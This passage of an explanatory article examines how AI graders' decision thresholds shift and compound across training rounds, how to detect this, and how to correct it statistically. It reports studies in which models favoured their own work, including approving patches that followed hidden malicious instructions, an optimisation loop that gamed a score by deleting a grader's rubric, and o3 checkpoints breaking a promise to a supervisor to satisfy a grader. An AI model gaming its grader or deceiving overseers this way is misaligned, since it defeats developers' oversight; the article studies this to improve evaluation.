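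If the target criterion is 0 and d' is 2, a grader misses 21% of harmful posts at an offset of 0.2, 31% at 0.5, and 53% at 1.07. Even with a low carry-over, the offset never returns to zero, because each round adds b₀ again.

### What raises or lowers the carry-over

Using the same model as grader and learner probably raises g, because the grader is unlikely to correct mistakes it would make itself. The model may also be lenient towards its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate the same code patches and computer actions both in a user's message and as something the model had produced earlier in the conversation. The models tended to rate work as more correct and less risky when it was presented as their own. In one setting, this presentation made them five times as likely to approve a code patch that had followed a malicious instruction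 hidden in the code.

This bias reduces sensitivity as well as shifting the threshold, because ratings rose more for bad work than for good work. The area under the ROC curve for distinguishing working patches from failing ones was 0.99 when the model rated a patch in a separate conversation, 0.92 when it rated its own patch in a later turn, and 0.89 when it did so in the same turn.

Telling a model that it had written the work made little difference to the bias. The bias was strongest when the model had actually just produced the work, and much weaker for work by other models or people, so a developer who tests a grader on a fixed set of examples could miss it. Presenting each answer as the user's, as suggested earlier for overconfidence, should avoid most of the effect if each answer also gets a new conversation. This wouldn't remove mistakes that the grader and learner share for other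 reasons.

The size of the shift also depends on which model each round starts from. In the earlier example, a constant reward gap of 0.05 in favor of "yes" raised a 50% item to 62%. If every round starts again from the original model, the item ends at 62% each time. If each round instead starts from the previous round's model and penalizes distance only from that model, the shifts add up, and the item goes to 62%, then 73%, then 82%, even though the grader hasn't changed.

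In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), restarting each training round from the original model was the most robust choice, although it limited how much training could change the model. A "gold" reward model represented true human preferences, so the researchers could see when training raised the learned reward without improving the answers.

In the same simulations, new labels from the gold model reduced this problem from round to round, though progress slowed after about three rounds. These labels helped because they were correct. New human labels wouldn't lower g if people shared the grader's bias, as may happen when raters prefer answers that agree with them.

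To reduce the carry-over, fresh labels also have to cover the biased feature. Hahm and colleagues mixed biased pairs into ordinary preference data and found that a 5% share spread their chosen word about as much as the original biased dataset did. The other 95% of the pairs probably contained little evidence for or against the word. In the toy model, replacing half the labels halves the carry-over, which would be too optimistic in a case like this.

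Rewards that a program can check should also lower g, since a program that runs a test doesn't inherit a language model's threshold. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what can happen when a language model's verdict is final. One model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of an AI grader of software quality, and the system kept whichever version came closest to the reference scores. One rewrite deleted the grading rubric. The grader stopped giving ratings, the system filled in a default score of 3 for everything, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.

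Wahi concludes that optimization selects for a grader's errors instead of averaging them out, and recommends that mechanical checks overrule AI verdicts. The example involves rewriting prompts, not training a model, but the reasoning is similar. The example also shows that a mechanical check is useful only if it measures what the developer wants, because the default score and the comparison that accepted it were both mechanical.

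### What experiments with repeated rounds found

The most direct tests come from self-rewarding training, in which one model writes answers, scores them and trains on its own preferences. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds of this with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The model got better at both following instructions and judging answers, so any bias it passed on did not prevent overall improvement.

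*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a step to train the judge. The model compared two of its own judgments of an answer, and DPO trained it towards the one it preferred. Over four rounds, Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. But the judge also became more generous, and its average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. By then, when it compared two judgments, it also preferred the one that gave the higher score nearly every time.

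This is the closest these experiments come to showing a threshold move over repeated rounds. Some of the increase may be justified, since the answers also improved. The higher scores may have done little harm within the loop, because DPO used only the ranking of answers to the same prompt. But a developer who scored answers with the final model and applied a fixed cutoff would accept more of them.

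Answer length gives clearer evidence of growth and of how to limit it. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), ordinary DPO made answers longer in each round, and by the third they were nearly three times as long as GPT-4's. A length penalty prevented most of this growth. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* instead used the shortest of the top-scoring answers as the preferred one and the longest of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one. Average length was 1,949 characters after the first round and 2,003 after the fourth.

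Some training loops run into other problems before a bias grows very far. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a version of Llama 3 8B trained on an AI judge's verdicts had length-adjusted win rates of 20.3%, 21.8% and 16.9% over three rounds. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) offers one reason such training can stall. As the model improves, its preferred and rejected answers become more alike, which leaves DPO with almost nothing to learn from.

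Hahm and colleagues saw a bias toward one word grow and then weaken over five rounds of training. Each round started again from the initial model and added new comparisons to the preference data. In the first three rounds, the favored word spread quickly to nearly all answers. It spread more slowly in the fourth round and much less in the fifth. By then, most of the new comparisons were between two answers that both contained the word, so it no longer predicted which one would win. But the model's answers also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

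Preference pairs can teach a model to favor a feature only if some answers have it and others don't. A labeling threshold has a similar limit, because a grader that already calls everything harmless can't become more lenient. The toy model leaves out limits of this kind.

In recent work, graders trained alongside the model have kept or improved their judging ability. The judge in *J-Zero* (2026) went from 92.6% to 94.0% accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, with the largest gain on chat answers. RM-Bench compares pairs of answers, which doesn't require a threshold, so the result can't rule out a shift in the judge's threshold.

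*RecurSE* (2026) tested different sources of feedback for a grader that checks answers against a rubric. Training worked best when a second copy of the grader checked its reasoning and both were updated together. When the checker was frozen at the start, the grader stopped improving early. A grader trained with a larger outside checker scored 79.8% on a health benchmark, compared with 85.9% for one trained with the jointly updated copy. When the grader was rewarded only for agreeing with itself, its performance collapsed.

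Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that, under certain assumptions, the effect of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially over self-rewarding rounds. In their analysis, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it, and a poor starting model is one with little confidence in its most likely answer. Repeated training raises that confidence but doesn't make the answer correct, so the result doesn't contradict the collapse described above.

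The earlier log-odds formula shows why. For a grader that answers "yes" or "no", the reward gap now equals the old log-odds, so

new log-odds = (1 + 1/β) × old log-odds

With β = 1, the log-odds double in every round. If the grader wrongly gives "yes" a 60% probability, that rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three rounds. An item at 50% stays there, so this kind of self-training would preserve an existing offset without enlarging it, but would make the grader increasingly overconfident.

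### Models that learn to follow the grader

A grader's errors may matter more late in training, because models can learn to pursue what they believe the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

A model that tries to please its grader and one that follows its developer act alike whenever the grader and developer want the same thing, so ordinary behavior can't show which of the two a model is doing. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents that made opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Any difference in behavior between the copies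 would show whose preferences had more influence.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish the task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

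The researchers found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, developers and the law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the others. The released o3 may behave differently because these checkpoints had no safety training.

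If a shifted grader scores such a model, the model may adopt the grader's standard even where it has learned that the developer wants something else. That could raise the carry-over in the toy model. The experiment didn't test this directly, because the researchers supplied the beliefs about the grader and never used the trained checkpoints to grade others.

### How much of the compounding story has been measured

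Comparing newer models with older ones can't show how much of a bias came from an earlier model's labels, because the models also differ in size, data and training methods. Some writers still present it as established that bias compounds from one model to the next. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), a commentary, argues that biased outputs influence people's decisions and writing, which then become training data, so each new model is more biased than the last. It cites studies in which newer models show some biases more strongly than older ones.

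There is more direct evidence for a few biases. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which political bias grew over repeated training cycles, even when the researchers prevented the general decline that training on a model's own text can cause. It also cites one in which a model's preference for its own answers grew during self-rewarding training. Together with the results on length and generous scoring, these findings show that a bias can grow over several rounds of training.

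The claim that a shift in the labeling threshold compounds from one generation of graders to the next is still an inference. None of the experiments described here measured a grader's threshold on the same labeled posts after every round, so there is no estimate of g for real graders.

Tracking how often each grader passes the newest answers would not be enough, because that rate can change even when the grader stays the same. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), the same grader was used throughout the training of an image model that shows people wearing different clothes. The share of rubric items it marked as failed fell from 11–14% early in training to 3%, then rose to 19%. The paper attributes these changes to inconsistent verdicts on images of similar quality, but changes in the images could also explain part of them.

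A fixed set of posts with trusted labels would avoid this confusion, and three rounds would give a first estimate of g. If the offset went from 0.20 to 0.30 to 0.35, for example, g would be (0.35 − 0.30) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.5. Further rounds would show whether g stays constant, which the toy model assumes without evidence.

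## How can a shift be detected?

The most direct way to detect a shifted threshold is to have people label a sample of the items and count the grader's errors separately for each class. Tests that need no human labels can catch some problems first, and comparing checkpoints can show which training stage caused a shift. The table lists the tests roughly from least to most demanding.

| Test | What it needs | What it can show | What it can't show |
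|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped order, reworded labels, empty or identical answers | Extra runs of the grader | Verdicts that don't depend on quality | Whether the threshold suits real items |
| Human-labeled sample | Several hundred labeled items or more | Both error rates, d' and c | Why the grader errs |
| Edits that should or shouldn't change the verdict | Edited items, and people to confirm the right verdicts | Which differences the grader misses | How often those differences occur in practice |
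| Checkpoint comparison | A saved copy from each training stage | Which stage moved the judgment | Whether the data or the objective moved it |

### Answers with nothing to choose between

A grader that is allowed to declare a tie should do so when two answers are identical. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests based on this idea, called a Judge Datasheet. The title refers to the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B pairs of empty answers, blank spaces and identical texts. Llama picked a winner in 67% of 120 trials, while the two Qwen models never did.

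The next test used 60 pairs of answers that covered the same checklist points in different words. Each grader judged every pair in both orders. A grader that picks the same answer both times is reacting to the wording, and one that picks the same position both times is reacting to the order.

| Verdicts across the two orders | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer both times | 3% | 45% | 0% |
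| Same position both times | 97% | 53% | 8% |
| A winner once, a tie once | 0% | 2% | 35% |
| A tie both times | 0% | 0% | 57% |

If each pair had been shown in only one order, Llama and Qwen 14B would have looked alike, because both picked a winner almost every time. Averaging over both orders would remove nearly all of Llama's false preferences but leave many of Qwen 14B's. The remaining preferences may not all be errors, since one wording can be clearer than another. They count as false here because the task defines quality by the checklist alone.

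When two answers were similar in length but differed by one checklist point, Llama chose the one that covered more 61% of the time, Qwen 14B 100% and Qwen 32B 94%. Llama reached 75% only once the difference was four points.

The researchers then gave Qwen 32B a firmer instruction to declare a tie when answers differed only in wording or style. Its rate of false preferences between equal answers fell from 26% to zero. But when one answer was better by a single point, it chose that answer only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and declared a tie the other half. It still always chose the better answer when the difference was five points.

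Usami and colleagues conclude that the prompt moved the threshold without improving the grader's ability to detect differences, and their numbers are consistent with this. If "one answer is better" counts as "yes", the original prompt gives a d' of about 2.2 and a criterion (c) of −0.45 for one-point differences. With the same d', a hit rate of 50% would imply false preferences in about 1.4% of trials, or fewer than two in 120, so finding none is unsurprising. The criterion would then be about +1.1, a very large shift from a change in instructions.

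The percentages come from three models on an artificial task with no human labels, so they probably won't hold for other graders. The method is easy to reuse because it takes only two runs per pair.

A labeler that reads one post at a time needs slightly different checks. The log-odds for an empty post can show which label the labeler favors without any evidence, even though "harmless" is the correct label for an empty post. AlDahoul and Zaki used a prompt without content for this purpose. The reversed questions and neutral labels described earlier can show whether the label words are affecting the result. Villuri and colleagues found that new labels can also change how well a model ranks the items, so it is best to run this check on posts whose correct labels are known.

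Passing these tests is only a start. A grader that correctly declares a tie between identical answers could still miss most offensive posts.

### How many labels are enough?

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as Zephyr's did on hate speech, so a team should report the false benign rate, the false alarm rate, d' and c instead of accuracy alone. Each error rate depends on only one class, so measuring how much harm a grader misses requires enough posts that really are harmful.

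Suppose the grader misses about 20% of harmful posts and the team wants to know this rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual approximation gives

n = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246

If 30% of posts are harmful, people would have to label about 820 random posts to find 246 harmful ones. If only 5% are harmful, they would have to label about 4,920. Halving the margin of error to 2.5 points would require four times as many posts.

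When harm is rare, the team can draw more posts from a group that is likely to contain it, such as those matching a keyword list, while still sampling some of the rest. The team then weights each post by the inverse of its chance of selection. This is safer than sampling only posts the grader flagged, which would leave out the harmful posts it missed, the errors the team wants to count.

With 246 posts in each class and a 20% error rate in each, the margin of error is about 0.13 for c and 0.25 for d'. A sample this size would reveal a threshold shift of 0.5 but could easily miss one of 0.1.

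Detecting a shift takes fewer posts when both graders judge the same ones. Suppose the old grader misses 49 of 246 harmful posts (20%) and its replacement misses 64 (26%). If each had judged a separate sample, chance could explain the difference. When both judge the same posts, the team can compare only the posts on which they disagree. If the new grader misses 20 posts that the old one caught and catches 5 that the old one missed, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

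Public benchmarks are cheaper than new labels, but a grader can match their labels for the wrong reasons. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested simple predictors that used only surface features of the text on five public datasets. Given both answers in a pair, the predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. In RewardBench, the shorter answer is labeled correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a grader that tended to choose short answers would score above chance without judging quality. A team learns more from labeling its own items, ideally with two people per item to show how often humans disagree.

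### Edits that should change the verdict

A grader can do well on many bias tests by ignoring most of what it reads. If it gave every text the same score, no change in length, tone or order would affect its verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* therefore measures two properties. The first, stability, is how often the verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't matter, such as a change of tone. The second, called responsiveness here to avoid confusion with d', is how often the verdict changes after a small edit that should change it.

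Stability and responsiveness have to be kept as separate scores because their average would be 0.5 both for a grader that gives every text the same score (stability 1, responsiveness 0) and for one that changes its verdict after every edit (stability 0, responsiveness 1).

The task was to judge whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits broadened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more forceful by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". Human annotators decided whether an edit changed the correct verdict, and the researchers required at least 75% agreement. Separate model families wrote, checked and graded the edits.

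The researchers tested seven graders in four subject areas and compared them at settings where stability was at least 0.90. Average stability was 0.945, but responsiveness was only 0.319, meaning that the verdict stayed the same after about two thirds of the edits that should have changed it. All seven graders responded more to edits that broadened a claim than to edits that made it more forceful, by an average of 12 percentage points. A grader like this could approve a paper's overconfident summary while correctly objecting to a claim that covers too many places.

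Part of this insensitivity may come from the pass threshold. Suppose a grader passes claims that score 5 or more out of 10. An edit that lowers a score from 8 to 6 doesn't change the verdict, even though the grader responded to it. If a changed verdict counts as a "yes", the averages correspond to a hit rate of 31.9% and a false alarm rate of 5.5%, which gives a sensitivity (d') of 1.1 and a criterion (c) of 1.0. With the same d' and a neutral criterion, the graders would change their verdict after about 71% of the edits that matter and 29% of those that don't. This is a rough calculation from averages over different graders, but it suggests that they were poor at detecting the changes and also had a high threshold for changing a verdict.

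The researchers recommend asking for ratings, which helps separate these two problems. If the ratings move in the right direction without crossing the threshold, a different threshold may help. If they don't move, the grader isn't detecting the difference.

Editing test examples is a good way to find a model's blind spots, but it can't show how often they matter. For a hate-speech labeler, useful edits might add or remove a slur's target, or quote the same words in order to condemn them. People still need to confirm which edits change the correct label.

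### Comparing checkpoints without being misled by the prompt

Once a team has found a shift, it can run the same items through the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints to see where the shift began. This needn't take much computing. AlDahoul and Zaki used about 30 hours of GPU time for all their studies, including those of models with 70 billion parameters. Making sure the checkpoints are comparable is harder.

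A base model may not handle the chat format properly, and Gupta and colleagues show how badly this can distort a comparison with a tuned model. The table gives the share of correct answers that models changed when a cue pointed to a wrong option. For each row and format, it covers only questions that both the base and tuned models answered correctly without the cue.

| Model | Chat format, base → tuned | Plain text, base → tuned |
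|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% → 62% | 70% → 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% → 37% | 71% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 48% | 75% → 58% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19% → 77% | 33% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% → 14% | 51% → 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20% → 15% | 25% → 8% |

In chat format, tuning seems to have made the first four models much more easily swayed. In plain text, the effect reverses or disappears in three of them. Only OLMo 2 still shows an increase, and that increase is no longer statistically significant when scoring uses the text the model writes instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

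The four base models looked nearly immune because they could hardly do the task in chat format. Without any cue, they answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly, which left between 31 and 51 questions for each comparison. Some of those correct answers may have been luck. A model that often picks the same letter regardless of the question will sometimes be right, and a cue won't necessarily change its answer.

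The same problem could make a base model look like a lenient or strict labeler. If it answers "harmless" to nearly everything because it doesn't follow the format, the tuned model will seem to have become stricter. Testing both models in plain text as well as in chat format, with a few worked examples in the prompt, should reveal this. The result can also depend on how the answer is read. Gupta and colleagues found that the most probable option letter matched the written answer in 94% to 100% of cases for the tuned models they checked, but in only 60% to 93% for base models in plain text.

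### Three pitfalls in measuring a change

AlDahoul and Zaki describe three further mistakes, each of which misled them at an earlier stage of their work on fact-checkers.

They first tried to account for the model's improvement at its task during training, to see whether its bias had grown faster than its ability. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the distance between answers to true and false claims had grown about 2.5-fold, so they multiplied the base model's job gap by 2.5 and subtracted the result from the final gap. This gave an increase of 0.069 in doubt toward lower-status posters. The raw increase was only 0.011, and on new claims it was −0.007.

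The two figures imply a gap of about −0.039 in the base model and −0.028 in the final one, so both were slightly lenient toward lower-status posters. The adjustment was based on an expected gap of −0.097 in the final model, so the smaller actual gap falsely appeared as new suspicion. AlDahoul and Zaki recommend reporting the raw change first and the rescaled one only as a check.

Tuning often stretches all the log-odds, so raw changes can make an existing bias look larger. The criterion, c, also depends on scale, because the same c means a larger shift in log-odds when d' is higher. If d' changes between checkpoints, a team should report the error rates and log-odds alongside c so that readers can see what changed.

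The second pitfall is drift in details that have nothing to do with the task, such as the favorite-color emoji mentioned earlier. AlDahoul and Zaki turned this drift into a margin of error. They made twelve comparisons between irrelevant details, measured how much each one changed with training, and removed the part that sampling error could explain. The remaining spread, σ, widens the interval around the effect of interest. They counted an increase Δ, with sampling error SE, as real only if

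Δ − 1.96 × √(SE² + σ²) > 0

For OLMo 2 32B, Δ was 0.023 and the drift σ was 0.006. The interval for Δ is roughly 0.006 to 0.040 with sampling error alone and 0.002 to 0.044 with drift included, so it only just excludes zero. A team testing a labeler could estimate drift the same way, by adding random usernames or posting times and measuring how much their effects change between checkpoints.

The third pitfall is that a test can fail without any visible error. Five of the 11 models AlDahoul and Zaki tried were unusable, but such failures still produced results that looked plausible. OLMo 2 1B and Tülu 3 8B barely separated true claims from false ones. After training, Olmo 3.1 32B put no more than 3% of its probability on the words "true" and "false", so comparing the two meant dividing one tiny number by another. OLMo 2 13B and Gemma 3 27B failed a check on whether they doubted posters with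 a record of false posts.

The researchers required every checkpoint to put at least half its probability on the answer words, separate true from false claims by at least 0.5 on their scale, and respond to the poster's record. They also recommend deciding on the analysis in advance, testing more than one training recipe, and confirming any surprising pattern on new items.

### When only the finished grader is available

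Developers of commercial graders usually keep the base and intermediate checkpoints private, so an outside team can run every test except the checkpoint comparison. The team can measure how far the threshold is from where it should be, but it can't determine whether training caused the error.

In their test of seven commercial models, AlDahoul and Zaki read token probabilities from only one, GPT-4o. They asked the other six to rate how likely a claim was to be false, from 0 to 100. These ratings showed effects that one-word verdicts did not. A poster's record of false posts raised all six models' ratings but hardly changed the verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

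A team without a base checkpoint can still use the same test to measure a model's bias. When the prompt contained no information about the poster, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini labeled 68% to 70% of true claims false. Their balanced accuracies of 0.63 and 0.62 imply that they also labeled more than 90% of false claims false. That puts c at roughly −1 for the answer "false", a strong bias toward that answer. A newsroom could act on this finding without knowing which training stage caused the bias.

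An audit applies only to the version tested. Sunkavalli's comparison of older and newer essay graders, described earlier, found that severity changed in every case. Before attributing a change to a new version, a team should run the old one twice to see how much its verdicts vary. For the Claude models that AlDahoul and Zaki tested, two runs of the same prompts agreed on 96% to 97% of verdicts, so a 3% disagreement between the old and new versions could be ordinary variation between runs.

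Some judgments are hard even for strong models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices with those of experienced researchers on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans.

Moving a threshold would not fix this, because choosing between two proposals doesn't require one. Either the models can't detect what the researchers detect, or they use different criteria. A strong bias toward the proposal in one position would also pull scores toward 50%, so a team that gets such a result should first test for this bias by swapping the order of the proposals.

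The benchmark in *TASTE* is too small to rank models that are a few points apart, since a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. A commenter on the post announcing *TASTE* also objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Claude Fable used few tokens and had no web search. More time might change both the human labels and the models' choices.

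Testing how well a model does a task is also a poor substitute for testing how well it grades that task. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human experts at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, and needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. That test measured work on eight fixed research problems, not choices between proposals, so the two results are compatible.

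Sherburn keeps the tasks private so that future models can't be trained on them. A team that reuses one labeled sample for every new grader should keep that sample private too, or a later grader may score well because it was trained on the answers.

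## How can a shift be corrected?

The right remedy depends on what went wrong. Moving the cut-off fixes a misplaced threshold but doesn't make the grader better at telling cases apart. Rescaling the probabilities fixes overconfidence but doesn't change any labels. A statistical correction can recover the correct total even when individual labels are wrong, which is enough for a researcher measuring how common hate speech is but doesn't help a moderator deciding on a single post.

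### Moving the cut-off

If a grader gives scores or probabilities, a team can set the cut-off itself. People label a sample, the grader scores the same items, and the team counts the misses and false alarms at each possible cut-off. The team then weights the two kinds of error by how serious they are and picks the cut-off with the lowest weighted total. It checks that cut-off on other labeled items, because the one that does best on a small sample does so partly by luck.

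Mistral's hate-speech labels illustrate how much moving the cut-off could help. In the audit *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Mistral missed 5.1% of the hateful tweets and flagged 60.4% of the others, so about 183 of its 500 labels were wrong. Moving its criterion from −0.95 to 0 without changing its sensitivity would make both error rates about 25% and reduce the number of wrong labels to about 123. No cut-off would bring that number much below 120, because the remaining errors come from Mistral's limited ability to tell the tweets apart. These estimates assume that Mistral's scores are equally spread for hateful and other tweets, and that the scores are available, though the audit did not record them.

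The right threshold depends on how the team will use the labels. Under the same assumptions, Mistral's own threshold would be best for a team that considers missing a hateful tweet about five times as bad as flagging a harmless one.

A new cut-off can't help if the scores cluster at one value, such as 8, because it can't separate identical scores. Changing the scoring range sometimes spreads them out, as described earlier. Rewording the prompt can also move a threshold, but less predictably, and Kotte recommends using it to diagnose a labeler's bias, not to repair it.

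### Rescaling confidence

Temperature scaling divides every log-odds x by one number T, which a team chooses so that the grader's confidence matches its accuracy on a labeled sample. It can't change which side of 50% a yes/no label falls on, because for any positive T

σ(x / T) > ½ exactly when x / T > 0, which is exactly when x > 0

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. A lenient grader therefore stays just as lenient if it continues to label at 50%.

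Adding a constant b, so that the new log-odds are x / T + b, also moves the threshold. Fitting T and b to the labeled sample is called Platt scaling, and it suits a grader that is both overconfident and biased toward one label. With or without b, the items keep their order as long as T is positive. If the grader is as confident in its wrong labels as in its right ones, rescaling can only make it less confident in all of them.

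*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* tested temperature scaling on four models trained with DPO or RLHF. On multiple-choice questions, it reduced their expected calibration error (ECE) from 14–20% to 6–11% without changing accuracy. The temperature did not always transfer well to data it wasn't fitted on. For OLMo 2 7B, it reduced ECE on a science test outside the calibration data only from 13.3% to 11.6%.

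### Correcting a total

When only the total matters, a team can work backwards from the error rates. Let s be the true share of harmful posts, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. The grader flags a share H of the harmful posts and a share F of the rest, so

reported share = s × H + (1 − s) × F

Solving for s gives

s = (reported share − F) / (H − F)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to model graders. Mistral labeled 75.2% of the tweets hateful, and its hit rate was 94.9%, so

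s = (0.752 − 0.604) / (0.949 − 0.604) = 0.148 / 0.345 ≈ 0.43

This is the true share. The result has to match because the error rates come from the same 500 tweets, so the example only demonstrates the arithmetic. In practice, a team would estimate the error rates on one sample and apply them to another.

The correction doesn't change individual labels, so the same 183 tweets are still mislabeled. It also makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.345 multiplies the standard error of the share in 500 tweets by 2.9, from 1.9 to 5.6 percentage points. Uncertainty about the error rates reduces precision further. If H and F are close together, the corrected figure is hardly informative and can fall below 0% or above 100%.

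*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also derives a confidence interval that accounts for both sources of uncertainty. In one example, the grader has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 30%, and it reports a share of 30%. With unlimited model labels, about 200 human labels give an interval narrower than 10 points. This case is favorable because the corrected share is zero and the interval can't extend below it. If the same grader reported 50%, the paper's variance formula implies that an interval this narrow would require about 880 human labels, half from each class.

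A team can reduce this number by labeling more items from the class that contributes more uncertainty. The paper suggests starting with about ten labels per class and using the results to decide how to divide the rest between the classes. For Mistral, about three quarters of the labels should go to non-hateful tweets, because the false alarm rate is harder to estimate.

*SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether AI systems seek power, applies the correction to its grader's results. The correction is especially useful when the behavior is rare, because false alarms can then outnumber real cases. For example, if a grader catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 3% of the others, a reported share of 4% means a true share of about 1.1%.

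The correction gives a wrong estimate if the model's error rates are different on the new data. Suppose Mistral labels a new collection of tweets in which 43% are again hateful, but the harmless ones are easier to recognize, so its false alarm rate falls to 50%. It would label 69% of the tweets as hateful, and correcting with the old false alarm rate of 60.4% would give an estimate of 26% instead of 43%. A team should therefore check the error rates in each group or time period before comparing them.

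### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a more general method. It uses model labels for a large collection and human labels for a random sample of the same kind of items. The team calculates the grader's average error on the human-labeled sample and subtracts it from the grader's average on the large collection:

estimate = average model label − average (model label − human label)

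In Mistral's case, 172 false alarms and 11 misses among 500 tweets give an average error of (172 − 11) / 500 = 0.322. Subtracting this from Mistral's average of 0.752 gives 0.43. The method also works for ratings. If a grader's essay marks are on average 0.8 points higher than people's marks for the same essays, the team subtracts 0.8 from the grader's overall average.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the method to model graders and gives its variance. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to rankings. The table uses published variance formulas to compare margins of error when 43% of items are harmful, people label 400 random items, and the number of model labels is unlimited. The better grader in the table is hypothetical.

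| Method | Mistral (H = 95%, F = 60%) | Better grader (H = 90%, F = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±4.9 points | ±4.9 points |
| Share correction | ±11.3 points | ±3.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.0 points | ±3.1 points |

A statistical correction can remove a poor grader's bias, but it can't make the grader's labels worth using. With Mistral's labels, the team would do no better than with its 400 human labels alone, and the share correction would more than double the margin of error. With the better grader, prediction-powered inference makes 400 human labels about as informative as 980 would be on their own.

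The share correction works better when the true share changes. Suppose Mistral keeps the same error rates in a community where only 10% of tweets are hateful. It would label 64% of them hateful. Subtracting the old average error would give 32%, while the share correction would give the true 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* favors the share correction for this reason. If a team can label a new random sample from each community, prediction-powered inference is safer because it doesn't assume that the error rates stay the same.

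### Retraining the grader

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* also proposes calibration-aware fine-tuning, which trains an already tuned model on questions with known answers. The researchers trained a small set of added weights, making five passes over 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 14–20% to 2–7%, and accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points.

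The standard version trains the model only to predict the letter of the correct answer. Adding an explicit penalty for miscalibration to this version made little difference, which fits the earlier explanation that cross-entropy loss already discourages overconfidence. A stronger version, which also trains on the text of the questions, raised the accuracy of Tülu 3 8B from 62% to 83% but left its ECE at 9%. Most of that gain was specific to the training subjects, since accuracy on the outside science test rose only from 78% to 80%.

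Temperature scaling did better than fine-tuning on one measure, giving lower errors for all four models when the researchers measured the calibration of every option's probability and not just the chosen one's. They tested only multiple-choice questions, so a team with a yes/no labeler would need to check the result on its own labels. The team should also test other kinds of text, because Laubrock found that fine-tuning can reverse a model's judgments on them.

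Other researchers have trained graders to resist specific biases. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, covered 12 biases, including preferences for longer answers, confident wording and citations of authorities. They started with existing preference pairs and had GPT-4o write additional bad answers with these features. They then had GPT-4o check that the original preferred answer was still better, and removed the 11.9% of new examples that failed this check.

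The researchers used reinforcement learning to train graders that write out a verdict, giving a reward of 1 for choosing the better answer. They trained reward models to score the preferred answer higher than every bad one. To measure the result, they counted how many initially correct verdicts became wrong after they added a biasing feature.

| Grader | Correct verdicts reversed | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, pairs with a biasing feature |
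|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no extra training | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Same, trained without the bias examples | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Same, trained with them | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B reward model, ordinary training | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Same, trained with the bias examples | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |

Both trained graders were more accurate on the pairs with a biasing feature than on the original pairs. This suggests that they learned to treat the features as signs of a bad answer, which would be easy because the added answers in the training data were always the worse ones. Such a grader might mark down a good answer for being long or citing a source. The written-verdict grader was also 3.7 points less accurate on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, than a grader given the same training without the bias examples.

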